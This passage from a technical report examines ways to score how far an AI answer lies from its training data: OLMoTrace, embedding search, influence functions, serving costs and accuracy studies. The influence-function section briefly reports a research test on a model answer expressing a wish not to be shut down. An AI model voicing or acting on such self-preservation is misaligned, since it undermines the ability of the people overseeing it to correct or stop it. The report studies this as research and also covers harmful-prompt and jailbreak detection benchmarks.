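OLMoTrace also requires that a span not continue past the end of a sentence or line, or begin or end partway through a word. It then keeps only the rarest spans, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer. It estimates a span's rarity by multiplying the frequencies of its tokens in the training data. Three tokens that each make up 1% of the data give a product of one in a million, and each further token makes the product smaller, so the filter tends to keep spans that are long or contain unusual words. Liu and colleagues first tried keeping the longest spans, but those led to less relevant documents.

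For each remaining span, OLMoTrace fetches up to ten documents, chosen at random if there are more. It joins overlapping spans into one highlight and combines extracts from the same document. Finally, it uses the user's question and the answer together as a query and ranks the documents with BM25, a standard search formula that favours documents containing the query's uncommon words.

Liu and colleagues timed the system on 98 conversations, with answers averaging 458 tokens. Finding the spans, filtering them and fetching the documents took 4.46 seconds per answer, not counting merging and ranking, on a machine with 64 virtual processors, 256 GB of memory and 40 TB of fast disk. Most of that time is spent reading from disk. Each search takes about 40 steps with two disk reads each, and the index has 12 parts, so each token of the answer requires about 960 reads. At 80,000 reads per second,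 the reads for a 458-token answer would take 5.5 seconds, slightly longer than the measured time, and those for a 2,000-token answer would take 24 seconds.

Later systems are much faster. *SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues, 2026) keeps a thinned-out copy of the index in memory, so each search needs only one disk read. On 1.4 trillion tokens of educational web pages, 95% of its exact searches finished within 0.34 milliseconds, compared with 11.05 milliseconds for infini-gram. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) introduces SimpleTrace, which rebuilds OLMoTrace's matching procedure for large batches of stored text. It ran about 19 times faster than the original on passages copied from Olmo 3's training data. Preparing the index for the 6 trillion tokens of Olmo 3's pretraining data still took 60,000 to 70,000 processor-hours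 and 52 TB of storage.

### What a match shows

Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat the retrieved documents as causes of the answer or as evidence for it. The wiring example shows why a match isn't evidence. "The brown wire is" and "wire is neutral" both occur in the corpus and overlap, so joining them would highlight an entire false sentence. OLMoTrace would keep only one span from an answer this short, but it could keep both from a longer one. SimpleTrace avoids the problem by joining two spans only if the combined text occurs in the corpus.

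Even a full match may come from a false or fictional text. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, a line from a story in the style of Tolkien matched a piece of fan fiction about hobbits. In another, the statement that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair matched web pages. This match was useful because the user could open the pages and judge them, which an overlap figure alone would not allow.

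The documents may not be about the same subject as the answer. Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to rate the documents' relevance, and its ratings mostly agreed with a human expert's. It rated 63% of the documents ranked first as relevant, and 55% of those ranked in the top five.

To turn matches into a distance score, a developer could use the length of the longest matching span or the share of the answer that falls inside long spans. Barmina and colleagues' measurements show that a minimum span length would be hard to choose. Of 2,000 everyday English sentences written by volunteers, they found 826 word for word in Olmo 3's pretraining data. After they removed such sentences from their test prompts, the remaining prompts still had matching spans of 6.5 to 8 tokens on average, and up to 49. Short matches therefore occur by chance in text that the model never saw.

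A minimum of 50 tokens excludes those, but it also excludes almost every ordinary answer. When Barmina and colleagues prompted three open models with everyday sentences, only 0.4–0.9% of the outputs contained a match that long. The figure rose to 1.4–2.8% with sentences chosen to resemble the training data, but more than 97% of the outputs would still have scored zero. These models had no post-training, so the rates for a chat assistant may differ.

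Long matches were also mostly routine text. With no prompt, 41% of Olmo 3's outputs contained a match of at least 50 tokens, and 72 of the 100 matching outputs that Barmina and colleagues inspected were code or coding exercises. Other models reproduced software licences and standard notices. A high overlap score would often mean that an answer contains boilerplate, so it is a poor measure of how well the training data covers the user's question.

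### Paraphrases and renamed variables

An answer can restate a well-documented fact in new words and have no long match in the training data. Even a curly quotation mark or a moved line break can prevent a match, as Nik Khah (2026) found in *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* when using infini-gram to count sentences from six classic novels. A 140-word paragraph typically returned no matches, although the corpora contained many copies of each book. An exact-match count is therefore the minimum number of times a passage appears in the training data.

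Computer code makes the problem easy to measure, because renaming a variable breaks a match without changing what the code does. In *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets*, Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2026) took fragments from 100,000 pieces of code and replaced some of the recurring names with random strings. They then tested how well OLMoTrace could find the originals. A search scored 100% if the correct source came first, 50% if it came second, 33% if it came third, and so on.

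| Fragment length in tokens | 7 | 15 | 30 | 60 | 120 | 480 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoTrace, average score | 26.1% | 31.4% | 39.2% | 44.3% | 53.4% | 67.3% |
| Hybrid method, average score | 10.5% | 35.0% | 68.9% | 89.6% | 95.4% | 99.3% |

Exact matching improved with longer fragments, but much more slowly than Gurioli and colleagues' hybrid method. A longer fragment contains more renamed variables, and each one splits a match in two, leaving short stretches of code that many files share. The hybrid method first uses embeddings to select 100 candidates. It then breaks the code into small overlapping pieces and compares how many each candidate shares with the fragment, so a renamed variable affects only the pieces that contain it. The table probably overstates the gap somewhat, because the hybrid's scores seem to come from a test in which only half the fragments had renamed variables.

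For ordinary prose, Yoneda and colleagues' SoftMatcha 2 allows some words to differ. It represents each word as a vector and accepts words with similar vectors, as well as a few added or missing words. In the 1.4 trillion tokens of web pages, 95% of searches for phrases of up to ten tokens took less than 0.28 seconds. An exact search there for "olympics gold medalist" would find 838 occurrences but miss the 95,816 occurrences of "olympic gold medalist".

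Looser matching also finds text that states different facts. "Olympics silver medalist" had a similarity of 84.8% to the original phrase, barely below the 86.4% of "olympic gold medalist". This can be an advantage for a score that measures only familiarity. Yoneda and colleagues found that the web pages contained a near-copy of one benchmark question, about two numbers with a sum of 25 and a difference of 11. The near-copy used a sum of 139 and a difference of 19, and its solution followed. A model trained on those pages would have been exposed to the method but not to the benchmark question's answer. The search still works word by word, so it doesn't treat "U.S." and "United States" as equivalent.

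### Searching by meaning

Comparing embeddings of whole passages can find a paraphrase that shares hardly any words with the answer. Kirchenbauer and colleagues measured training density this way, and at least one company, Guide Labs, has built a similar search into its model. The company's February announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), said the model can trace any token it generates to its training data. The June technical report, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), claims more narrowly that the model retrieves the training data its output most resembles. It states that this retrieval measures similarity and doesn't establish influence.

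Guide Labs split the training data into about 11 billion passages and used a separate model to turn each one into an embedding, a list of 1,024 numbers. To trace an answer, the system divides it into passages and averages Steerling's hidden states over each. A small network then converts each average into the format of the stored embeddings, and the system finds the stored embeddings closest to it. Compression reduces each embedding from 4,096 bytes to 64, so the index takes up about 808 GB. Olmo 3's exact-match index takes up 52 TB, though Olmo 3's corpus is about four times larger. When Guide Labs searched for 1,000 passages taken from the index, the correct passage was among the top ten results 96.8% of the time.

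This design could produce a real distance score, since the similarity to the nearest passage varies smoothly. But the distance would depend on the separate embedding model, because Guide Labs trained the small network to reproduce that model's embeddings. Steerling has a built-in way to show which concepts contributed to an answer, but its training-data search is closer to an add-on that a developer could attach to another model.

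The technical report's example also shows that a high similarity score may not mean a passage supports the answer. A user asks whether to put all their savings into one stock, and the model recommends diversifying. The three retrieved passages all have a similarity of 0.96, but one of them warns about the risk of missing a good time to enter the market, which is related but doesn't support the advice. Guide Labs' wording is sometimes looser outside the technical report. Its *Alignment Without Retraining* refers to "the specific training documents that shaped" an output, but similarity alone can't establish that those documents shaped it.

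### Which examples changed the answer?

Influence methods try to answer the causal question directly. They estimate how the model's answer would change if a particular training text had counted slightly more during training. For a training text z and an answer a to a question q, the standard approximation is

$$I(z)=\nabla_\theta \log p(a\mid q)^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta \log p(z)$$

Each ∇ term is a gradient, which lists how changes in the model's parameters, θ, would affect the probability of a text. The Hessian matrix, H, measures how sharply the training error curves in each direction, which determines how far an extra copy of z would move the parameters. Suppose a model has two parameters, H has 1 and 4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and the answer's gradient is (2, 1). A training text with gradient (3, 4) has an influence of 2×3/1 + 1×4/4 = 7, so it makes the answer more likely.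 A text with gradient (−1, 4) has an influence of −1, so it makes the answer slightly less likely.

Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023) reports influence estimates for models with up to 52 billion parameters. One test examined an answer expressing a wish not to be shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential texts shared phrases such as "continue existing" with the answer but were otherwise irrelevant. For the largest model, they shared themes, such as survival instinct, more than wording. English texts also strongly influenced the same exchange translated into Korean and Turkish, and an exact search of the Korean answer would never find those texts. Liu and colleagues chose verbatim matching partly because they assumed that texts with the same wording are likely to be influential, but Anthropic's results suggest that this assumption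 holds less well for larger models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) accordingly treats OLMoTrace mainly as a tool for finding text that a model may have memorized.

The formula takes a lot of computation because it requires a gradient for every candidate training text, and a full gradient contains as many numbers as the model has parameters. In Goodfire's recent *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, a gradient-based method took 128 hours on an H100, a powerful AI chip, to rank 378,000 post-training examples by their contribution to one harmful behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. At the same rate, ranking OLMo 2's 3.2 billion training documents would take more than a million hours. A developer could compute the gradients once and store them in compressed form, but would still have to compare every new answer with billions of them and recompute them after any further training.

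Goodfire's alternative compared hidden states and took about 12 hours. Removing the 30,000 examples it ranked highest and then retraining reduced the harmful behaviour by 63%, which is good evidence that those examples helped cause it. But this method explains only one behaviour, chosen in advance, and retraining a model to check each answer is impractical.

Researchers who work with whole corpora usually narrow the data before estimating influence. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026) describes a study that traced Olmo 3's social reasoning to its training data. The data contained about 1.26 billion documents, too many to analyse individually, so the researchers sampled 5.68 million, less than half of 1%. They then calculated how much each category of document influenced an entire benchmark, so the results don't show what influenced a single answer. Xia and colleagues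 estimated influence only for the 20 similar texts they retrieved per answer. This keeps the computation manageable but misses any influential text that the search didn't find.

### Who can run the search?

Exact matching, embedding search and influence methods all require the training data, and few developers publish theirs. Barmina and colleagues could use only models with complete public training data, which ruled out most open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Ai2 says Olmo 3 is one of the few exceptions and that the updated version, Olmo 3.1, also keeps its data, code and training decisions open.

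A company that keeps its training data private could still run the search itself. Liu and colleagues note that OLMoTrace works for any model whose provider has the full training data, but they warn that showing the documents could expose copyrighted text, personal information and toxic material. The company could publish only a score, but outsiders couldn't check it. Even a score might reveal what the company trained on, because a user could ask the model to repeat a long passage and see whether the score indicated a match.

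Outsiders can't easily reconstruct the missing information from the model's behaviour. A model should predict text better if that text was in its training data, but in Nik Khah's results this effect was weak. A 1-billion-parameter model's predictions distinguished sentences in its training data from similar sentences outside it with an AUROC of only 0.60, and it made no clear difference whether the data contained one copy or several hundred. The AUROC reached 0.83 only for famous lines, which typically had more than a thousand copies. Perplexity therefore can't replace a search of the training data, at least for checking whether the data contained a particular sentence.

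Another large public corpus can be searched instead, but its counts may be very different from those in the model's training data. Nik Khah compared how often 747 sentences from the novels appeared in the training data of two model families, OLMo 2 and Pythia, and found a rank correlation of just 0.15. A typical sentence from *Moby Dick* appeared about a hundred times in one corpus and ten times in the other. The two corpora might be more similar in which subjects are common than in how often individual sentences appear, but a label based on a substitute corpus should still be marked as such.

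## How much time and computing does a live score add?

OLMoTrace took 4.46 seconds to search the training data for one answer. Scoring against a compact reference set can be thousands of times faster, but the system still has to obtain the score's inputs, such as hidden states or embeddings, compute the score, and store the reference set or a summary of it. The user may also have to wait.

Calculating the perplexity of an answer adds almost no overhead, because the model already computes the token probabilities. The perplexity of a question takes more work, because serving software normally computes next-token probabilities only at the end of the prompt. A likelihood ratio adds even more overhead, because it needs a second model that has to stay in memory and process the text too.

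How long the user waits depends on which text the score covers and when the score appears. Chat services usually show an answer while the model is still writing it, and a score for the question, or one shown after the answer, doesn't have to delay the first word. But if a score for the answer must appear before it, the service has to hold the answer back until the model finishes writing it. At 50 tokens per second, the user would wait at least ten seconds for a 500-token answer, however fast the scoring is.

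### A worked estimate

A model with 70 billion parameters and hidden states of 8,192 numbers uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition to generate a token. Each token therefore takes about 140 billion operations, or somewhat more in a long conversation.

Multiplying by the inverse covariance matrix takes nearly all the computation in a full Mahalanobis distance. The matrix has 8,192 × 8,192 entries, or about 67 million, and each needs one multiplication and one addition. That makes about 134 million operations per token, so scoring every token at one layer adds about 0.1% to the model's arithmetic. The matrix takes up 268 MB at four bytes per entry, compared with 140 GB for the model at two bytes per parameter.

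Other designs change these figures a lot:

| Design | Operations | Storage |
|---|---|---|
| One layer, every token | 134 million per token | 268 MB |
| One layer, average over the answer | 134 million per answer | 268 MB |
| One layer, only 256 directions, every token | 4 million per token | 8 MB |
| All 80 layers, every token | 10.7 billion per token | 21 GB |
| Nearest neighbours among 40,000 stored texts | 655 million per answer | 1.3 GB |

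Scoring all 80 layers adds almost 8% to the arithmetic. A relative distance doubles that increase because it uses a second matrix. The Mahalanobis matrix stays the same size however many reference texts the developer uses, but nearest-neighbour storage grows with every text, and a billion uncompressed vectors would take up 33 TB.

*Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models* measures the running time added by a method that computes a relative Mahalanobis distance for every generated token at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B, using tokens from the model's own good answers as the reference set. By the same arithmetic as above, this should add about 13% to the operations. The two best versions of the method added 5.3% and 7.6% to the running time. Time probably grew less than the number of operations because a chip can score many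 tokens together but has to generate them one at a time, reading the model's parameters from memory at each step. A small trained classifier that reads hidden states from a single layer added only 0.04% to the running time.

### Getting hidden states out of a busy server

Those timings come from research software, which gives easy access to hidden states. Commercial services use a serving engine, a program that schedules many users' requests on the same chips. The standard version of vLLM, one of the most widely used engines, gives no access to the model's internal states, according to *vLLM Hook v1* (2026), which describes a plug-in that adds it.

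Reading the hidden states is awkward because vLLM processes many requests in a single pass to keep the chips busy (Khatri, 2026, *Undercurrent*). A piece of one user's long prompt may be processed alongside the latest token of dozens of other answers. The hidden states come out as one large table with a row for each token. Requests join and leave at every step, so a given row may belong to a different user at the next step. Khatri's library therefore works out the owner of every row again at each step.

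The library then copies the rows it needs from the AI chip to the computer's main memory. One hidden state of 8,192 numbers takes up only 33 KB, but with 80 layers and 100 simultaneous requests, the library would have to copy about 260 MB each time every request generates one token. Scoring on the chip avoids this copying. *GateWatch* (2026) does so for a different kind of monitor, which checks logical rules about features in the hidden states. It processes each layer's hidden states while that layer runs and doesn't save them. A Mahalanobis score could work in the same way, but its matrix would have to stay in the chip's memory.

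A developer also has to choose whether generation waits for the score. If it does, the system can stop an answer before the next token, but in vLLM a pause for one user's score can stall every request in the batch. If the score is only used for a label, generation doesn't need to wait, so the system can use Khatri's asynchronous mode, in which the engine puts hidden states in a queue and continues generating. By default, each queue holds 32 entries and drops the oldest when it is full. An average over the answer would then miss some tokens whenever the scorer fell behind, and the same answer could get a different score on a busier server. Another setting keeps every entry but slows generation.

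A live score can also be wrong without any warning. In vLLM's version of Llama-type models, each layer returns its hidden state as two parts that the next layer adds together. A developer who fits the mean and covariance with ordinary research software, and then reads only the first part in vLLM, would measure the distance of the wrong vector. Khatri's library adds the parts together, but it supports only a narrow range of vLLM versions, and by default it stops if the model runs on several workers, as a 70-billion-parameter model usually does.

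### Looking at tokens before averaging them

AP-OOD, Hofmann and colleagues' alternative to plain averaging, takes more computing but can distinguish texts whose tokens have the same average. In a simplified version of their example, every familiar text has one token at (1, 1) and one at (−1, −1), while an unfamiliar text has tokens at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both kinds of text average to (0, 0), so no score based on the average can tell them apart.

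AP-OOD instead uses a set of directions and, for each one, gives more weight to the tokens that point that way. Along the direction (1, 1), the familiar text's tokens have values of 2 and −2. With weights of about 98% and 2%, their weighted average is 1.93. The unfamiliar text's tokens both have a value of 0, so their average is 0 whatever the weights. The squared difference is about 3.7, compared with 0 for plain averaging. AP-OOD learns its directions from the reference texts and doesn't change the language model.

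Using 100,000 of the BBC summarizer's training examples as the reference set, AP-OOD separated CNN and Daily Mail articles from BBC ones with an AUROC of 0.975. At a cut-off that wrongly flagged 5% of BBC articles, it missed 12.9% of the CNN and Daily Mail articles, while Mahalanobis distance missed 92.2%. The benefit was much smaller in translation, where the average AUROC for input text rose from 0.710 to 0.748.

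Hofmann and colleagues also tested a small general language model, Pythia-160M, with a reference set from the Pile, the public collection it was trained on. Few other results measure distance from a model's real pretraining data. Over five kinds of unfamiliar text, including tweets, clinical notes and company reports, AP-OOD averaged 0.867, perplexity 0.776 and Mahalanobis distance 0.678. But at the 5% cut-off, AP-OOD missed 56% of the unfamiliar texts on average.

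They timed the methods on the summarizer, using one A100 chip and a batch of 32 articles of 512 tokens each:

| Step | Time for the batch |
|---|---|
| Reading the articles | 28.43 ms |
| Mahalanobis score | 0.52 ms |
| AP-OOD score | 6.58 ms |
| Writing the summaries | 34,940 ms |

AP-OOD took almost 13 times as long as Mahalanobis distance because it compares every token with its learned directions, while the Mahalanobis score needs only one multiplication by the matrix per article. AP-OOD still took only 0.02% as long as writing the summaries. Both scores are ready before the first word of a summary, so a system that rejects unfamiliar inputs could save the 35 seconds of writing. The summarizer is small by current standards, and Hofmann and colleagues leave tests on large models to future work.

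### Separate embedding models

A developer without access to hidden states can score the text itself. Ganguly and colleagues do this in Trust the Typical, which passes each prompt through three external embedding models (Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, BGE-M3 and E5-Large-v2). In each embedding space, the detector draws a neighbourhood around each of its roughly 40,000 harmless reference prompts, just large enough to include that prompt's nearest neighbours in the reference set. It then checks whether a new prompt falls inside any of these neighbourhoods, and counts how many. It also draws a neighbourhood around the new prompt and checks how much of the reference set falls inside. This gives four numbers per embedding model, twelve in all. A statistical model fitted to these numbers for harmless prompts combines them into one score.

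Half of the twelve numbers depend on the size of the neighbourhood around a new prompt, which in turn depends on the other new prompts in the same batch. The same prompt could therefore get a different score in a different batch. When Ganguly and colleagues removed these numbers, the detector still caught 95% of harmful prompts, but the share of harmless prompts it wrongly flagged rose from under 2% to between 21% and 35%. A live label would have to use the detector without these numbers, wait for a batch to fill, or compare each answer with a stored set of stand-in prompts.

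The full detector's results vary widely. These are for the version that uses a one-class support vector machine, a method for drawing a boundary around normal data:

| Harmful texts | AUROC | Harmless prompts wrongly flagged when catching 95% |
|---|---|---|
| OffensEval, offensive tweets | 0.994 | 2.0% |
| PolyGuard, coding requests that break a policy | 0.995 | 1.0% |
| Civil Comments, toxic online comments | 0.968 | 17.2% |
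| AdvBench, direct harmful requests | 0.958 | 17.3% |
| JailbreakBench, attempts to bypass safety rules | 0.862 | 45.4% |
| HarmBench, varied harmful requests | 0.810 | 58.5% |
| XSTest, borderline requests | 0.580 | 87.6% |

The best results partly reflect differences in genre. The harmless prompts are mostly instructions to an assistant, while the OffensEval texts are tweets, so a detector could separate them without recognizing anything offensive. Likewise, the coding test compares harmful coding requests with harmless prompts on general subjects. The comparison with other systems is also less one-sided than it first appears. On OffensEval, Ganguly and colleagues quote a 75.2% false positive rate for the best competitor, a guard model called DuoGuard, but their own results include a rate of 51.7% for Google's Perspective API. On Civil Comments, Perspective did slightly better than Trust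 the Typical.

The detector did no better than chance, with an AUROC of about 0.5, on an Anthropic dataset of paired replies in which people had preferred one reply and rejected the other. The preferred replies served as the reference set, but many contained profanity, and the two replies in a pair often differed by only a few words. On 46 harmful requests that imitated students' questions, the detector reached an AUROC of 0.98, with 1,250 ordinary instructions as the reference set. Ganguly and colleagues conclude that the detector depends on a carefully chosen reference set. Their own reference set may not be entirely clean, since an appendix lists the same Anthropic dataset among the sources of the 40,000 prompts.

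The scores behind these figures measure distance from a reference set that represents harmless use, not from the training data of the model that answers. The embeddings also come from other models, so a prompt gets the same score whichever language model answers it. A question about a rare disease could look distant because few of the 40,000 reference prompts are about medicine, even if the answering model had trained on thousands of papers about it.

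Ganguly and colleagues built the detector into vLLM, where it checked answers every 20 tokens as they were being generated, in batches of 32. On an H200 chip, generating answers to 500 prompts took 6.44 seconds with the detector and 6.34 without it, an overhead of 1.5%. For 5,000 prompts, the times were 40.29 and 38.01 seconds, an overhead of 6%. Loading the detector added a one-time delay of about ten seconds. The overhead was low because the embedding models ran while the chip would otherwise have been partly idle.

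The language model in this test, OPT-125M, had only 125 million parameters, far fewer than the three embedding models. The detector was also lighter, with 1,000 harmless prompts as its reference instead of 40,000. Ganguly and colleagues chose a small model because it generates text quickly, which makes it harder for the detector to keep up. A larger model takes longer to generate each token, so the relative overhead should be smaller, but on a busy server it may also leave less idle time for the embedding models to use.

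Frequent checks would probably add a noticeable amount of computing. The three embedding models together use roughly 2 billion operations per token. If each check covers the whole answer so far, a 500-token answer needs 25 checks, and the embedding models process 6,500 tokens. This takes about 14 trillion operations, a fifth of the 70 trillion that a 70-billion-parameter model uses to write the answer. A single check at the end would add only about 1.5%. In a separate test on finished answers, the detector took 60 to 156 milliseconds per batch of 8 to 64 answers, a delay that few users would notice.

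### Counting rare words

*The Surprising Universality of LLM Outputs* (Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin, 2026) describes a method that needs neither a second model nor an AI chip. The method ranks each token by how often it occurs in the answer and compares that rank with the token's frequency rank in 4 billion tokens of Wikipedia. "Phosphorylation", for example, ranks about 45,000th in Wikipedia. If it ranks third in a short paragraph on biochemistry, the ratio is 15,000, or about 14 on the method's logarithmic scale. The method can also include the language model's own token probabilities when they are available.

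On an ordinary processor, the calculation took 2.6 microseconds per token and 0.139 milliseconds per passage, assuming the system already knows where the names, dates and quantities are. Finding them with standard software raised the time per passage to 10.5 milliseconds, a more realistic figure for a label. On a benchmark of errors in news summaries, scores averaged over every token had an AUROC of 0.466 for detecting errors, slightly worse than chance. Using only names, dates and quantities raised the AUROC to 0.558.

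The main test on the same benchmark used a different procedure and gave an AUROC of 0.585. The method did best on names missing from the source article (0.646) and showed no clear signal for errors such as a pronoun that refers to the wrong person. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin acknowledge that it can't detect a false statement in ordinary vocabulary. "The brown wire is neutral" would get an unremarkable score, while a correct paragraph about phosphorylation would get a high one. They therefore propose using it as a first filter to choose which answers get a slower check.

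### Generating more answers

The slower check is often repeated sampling, which generates another 5 to 20 answers to the same question and compares them. It measures how consistent the answers are instead of how far they lie from the training data, so it needs no reference set. Based on earlier publications, Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin put its AUROC for detecting errors at about 0.75. Their own method scored about 0.58.

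They estimate that their method is 100,000 times faster, but they didn't time the two methods on the same machine. They assumed that one answer takes four seconds, so five take 20 seconds. If the fair comparison is the 10.5 milliseconds that includes name-finding, their method is about 1,900 times faster. In the measurements on Llama 3.1 8B, methods that sampled five extra answers added between 315% and 700% to the running time. The low end is below the 500% expected from generating five answers separately, probably because the model can generate several answers at once.

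With parallel generation, the extra answers can also start at the same moment as the first, so the result can be ready soon after the visible answer ends. This shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the computing. For a 500-token answer from the 70-billion-parameter model, five more answers take 350 trillion operations, about 5,000 times as many as a Mahalanobis score on every token at one layer.

A score that takes little computing can reduce the extra work by choosing which answers to sample again. In a preliminary test on the news summaries, Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin used such a score to send 10% of inputs to a detector that needs more computing, and kept most of that detector's accuracy. Sampling five extra answers for one question in ten would add an average of half an answer per question. But this depends on the first score picking the right tenth, and theirs misses errors worded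 in ordinary vocabulary.

The timings below come from different models and machines, so they are comparable only in rough size.

| Method | Access needed | Added time | When the score is ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity of the answer | Token probabilities | Almost none | During or after the answer |
| Likelihood ratio | Token probabilities from two related models | A second model's pass over the text | Before the answer for the question alone, otherwise after |
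| Mahalanobis distance on averaged hidden states | Hidden states | 0.52 ms per batch of 32 | Before the answer for the question, after it for the answer |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance on every token and layer | Hidden states and graded answers | 5.3–7.6% | After the answer |
| AP-OOD | Hidden states | 6.58 ms per batch of 32 | Before the answer for the question, after it for the answer |
| Trust the Typical, every 20 tokens | Text and three embedding models | 1.5–6% with a very small language model | During the answer |
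| Trust the Typical, once | Text and three embedding models | 60–156 ms per batch of 8–64 | After the answer |
| Word frequency | Text | 0.139 ms, or 10.5 ms with name-finding | During or after the answer |
| OLMoTrace | Text and an index of the full training data | 4.46 s | After the answer |
| Five further answers | Ability to question the model repeatedly | 315–700% | After the answer |

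## Does a large distance predict a wrong or unsafe answer?

Most distance scores take little computation, so the case for showing one depends mainly on whether distant answers are worse than near ones. In 2024, Kirchenbauer and colleagues tested this with LMD3, a method that compares a model's performance on a question with the density of training text near that question.

They measured density with a kernel density estimate, which averages the contributions of all the training texts:

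$$\text{density}(q)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}K_h(x_i,q)$$

Here q is the question's embedding, the xᵢ are the embeddings of the n training texts, and K is the kernel, the function that converts a distance into a contribution. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, exp(−distance²/2h²), where the bandwidth h sets how quickly contributions fade with distance. With h = 0.5, a text at distance 0 contributes 1, a text at distance 0.5 contributes 0.61 and a text at distance 1 contributes 0.14. With h = 0.1, a text at distance 0.5 contributes about 0.000004, so only near-copies contribute noticeably.

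Averaging over billions of texts for every question would take too long, so Kirchenbauer and colleagues computed the contributions of the 1,000 nearest neighbours exactly and estimated the rest from a random sample of 10,000 texts. The combined estimate weights each part by its share of the corpus. In a corpus of 3.5 billion segments, the 1,000 neighbours get a weight of one in 3.5 million and barely affect the estimate. The researchers therefore also analysed the neighbours' contributions separately.

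The reference set in their fine-tuning experiment was the fine-tuning data, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions to which they deliberately added test material. They chose 1,000 of the 14,042 MMLU test questions and had GPT-4 Turbo paraphrase each one three times. They then trained versions of Llama 2 7B on different mixtures of paraphrases and exact copies. The leaked questions had higher density, the models answered them more accurately, and density reliably predicted accuracy.

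This shows that density can detect questions the model has practically seen before, which is an extreme case of good coverage. In another experiment, closer to what a label would have to do, the researchers removed the training questions on one broad subject at a time. The density around test questions on that subject fell as expected, but accuracy changed only slightly and inconsistently, and removing mathematics had a surprisingly large effect on biology questions.

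The pretraining experiment used Pythia 6.9B and 50-word segments of its training corpus. It measured perplexity instead of accuracy, so it tested whether the model predicted a text better when the training data contained similar text.

| Text to predict | Effect of higher density among neighbours | Effect of shorter average distance to neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Segments of the corpus | Better prediction | Better prediction |
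| MMLU questions | None (p = 0.95) | Better prediction |
| Correct answers to MMLU questions | Slightly better prediction | Better prediction |
| OpenOrca questions | Better prediction | Better prediction |
| OpenOrca reference answers | None | None |

Even the statistically clear effects were small. For corpus segments, density estimated from the random sample alone showed a weak relationship in the opposite direction. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest that in a space with many dimensions, a text that is fairly close to many random texts is not close to any particular one. The two rows for answers matter most for a label, because a model that assigns the correct answer a low probability will probably give a different one. One of these rows shows a slight effect and the other shows none.

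### Rare facts and similar texts

Counting documents about a specific fact gives much stronger results. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the training documents that mention both the subject of a question and its correct answer. For "Where was Dante born?", they counted documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered 25% of trivia questions with about 10 such documents and over 55% of those with about 10,000.

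People who could read the relevant background text did best on the questions with the fewest relevant training documents, so questions about rare facts are probably not harder in themselves. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy dropped sharply on the questions that had lost many documents, which suggests that the documents had caused the correct answers.

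A live label can't use this count because it requires the correct answer. The label could instead count documents that mention Dante, but an obscure fact about a famous person would then look well covered. Kandpal and colleagues found that such counts stop predicting accuracy for the rarest facts, those with fewer than five relevant documents. Another option is to count documents that mention both Dante and the city the model names, but a wrong answer such as Ravenna, where Dante died, can also score well because many documents must mention both.

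A substitute corpus may be a fair guide to which facts are common when developers lack the model's own training data. Kandpal and colleagues ranked trivia questions by their document counts in five corpora, and the rank correlations between corpora ranged from 0.87 to 0.97. These are far higher than the 0.15 that Nik Khah found for individual sentences from novels.

General similarity of text predicts much less. In *Data Similarity is Not Enough to Explain Language Model Performance*, Yauney, Reif and Mimno (2023) compared benchmarks with two pretraining corpora, the Pile and C4, using word overlap, embeddings and perplexity. Similarity did matter in their first case, where Pythia 6.9B had to decide whether a post came from a forum on bicycles or one on theoretical computer science. The model did best in English, the main language of its training data, and its accuracy fell steadily as the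 researchers translated more of each post.

Across the varied tasks of BIG-bench Lite, however, none of 30 correlations between similarity and performance was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Within a task, the questions that Pythia answered correctly were no closer to any document in the Pile than those it got wrong. Which tasks appeared close to the training data also depended on the similarity measure used.

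An experiment by Yauney and colleagues on forum posts shows one reason for this. When they asked the model whether each post had been written before or after noon, its accuracy fell to chance. The posts were just as close to the training data as before, but the task was nearly impossible. A distance score computed on the text can't reflect that change in difficulty. They tested models of up to about 7 billion parameters and note that their benchmarks may all have been so close to the training corpora that the remaining differences in distance didn't matter.

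Newer experiments mostly confirm the pattern for facts. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that several models with open training data answer more accurately about people and things that appear often in that data. The frequency of the name used in the question also predicted accuracy. For standard names, though, how often the person or thing appeared under any name predicted accuracy better, so a search for exact wording would miss some of the relevant training text.

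In *NanoKnow*, Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026) searched the 97 million educational web pages used to pretrain nanochat, a family of small open models, for pages that actually answered each question. In the versions with about 2 billion parameters, accuracy was more than twice as high on questions with more than 50 such pages as on questions with 1 to 5. One 1.9-billion-parameter version answered only 0.8% of search-engine questions correctly when the researchers had found no supporting page, and 19.6% when they had found at least one. For this model, the lack of a supporting page almost always meant a wrong answer, but the model also got about 80% of the questions with a supporting page wrong.

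In contrast, *Feedback Friction* (2025) found no clear correlation between performance on PopQA, a set of factual questions, and how often the answer's words appeared in training data. The share of correct answers over 100 attempts at the same question was a better guide to performance, but calculating it requires knowing the correct answer. This result may differ because word frequency is a cruder measure than a count of pages that state the fact.

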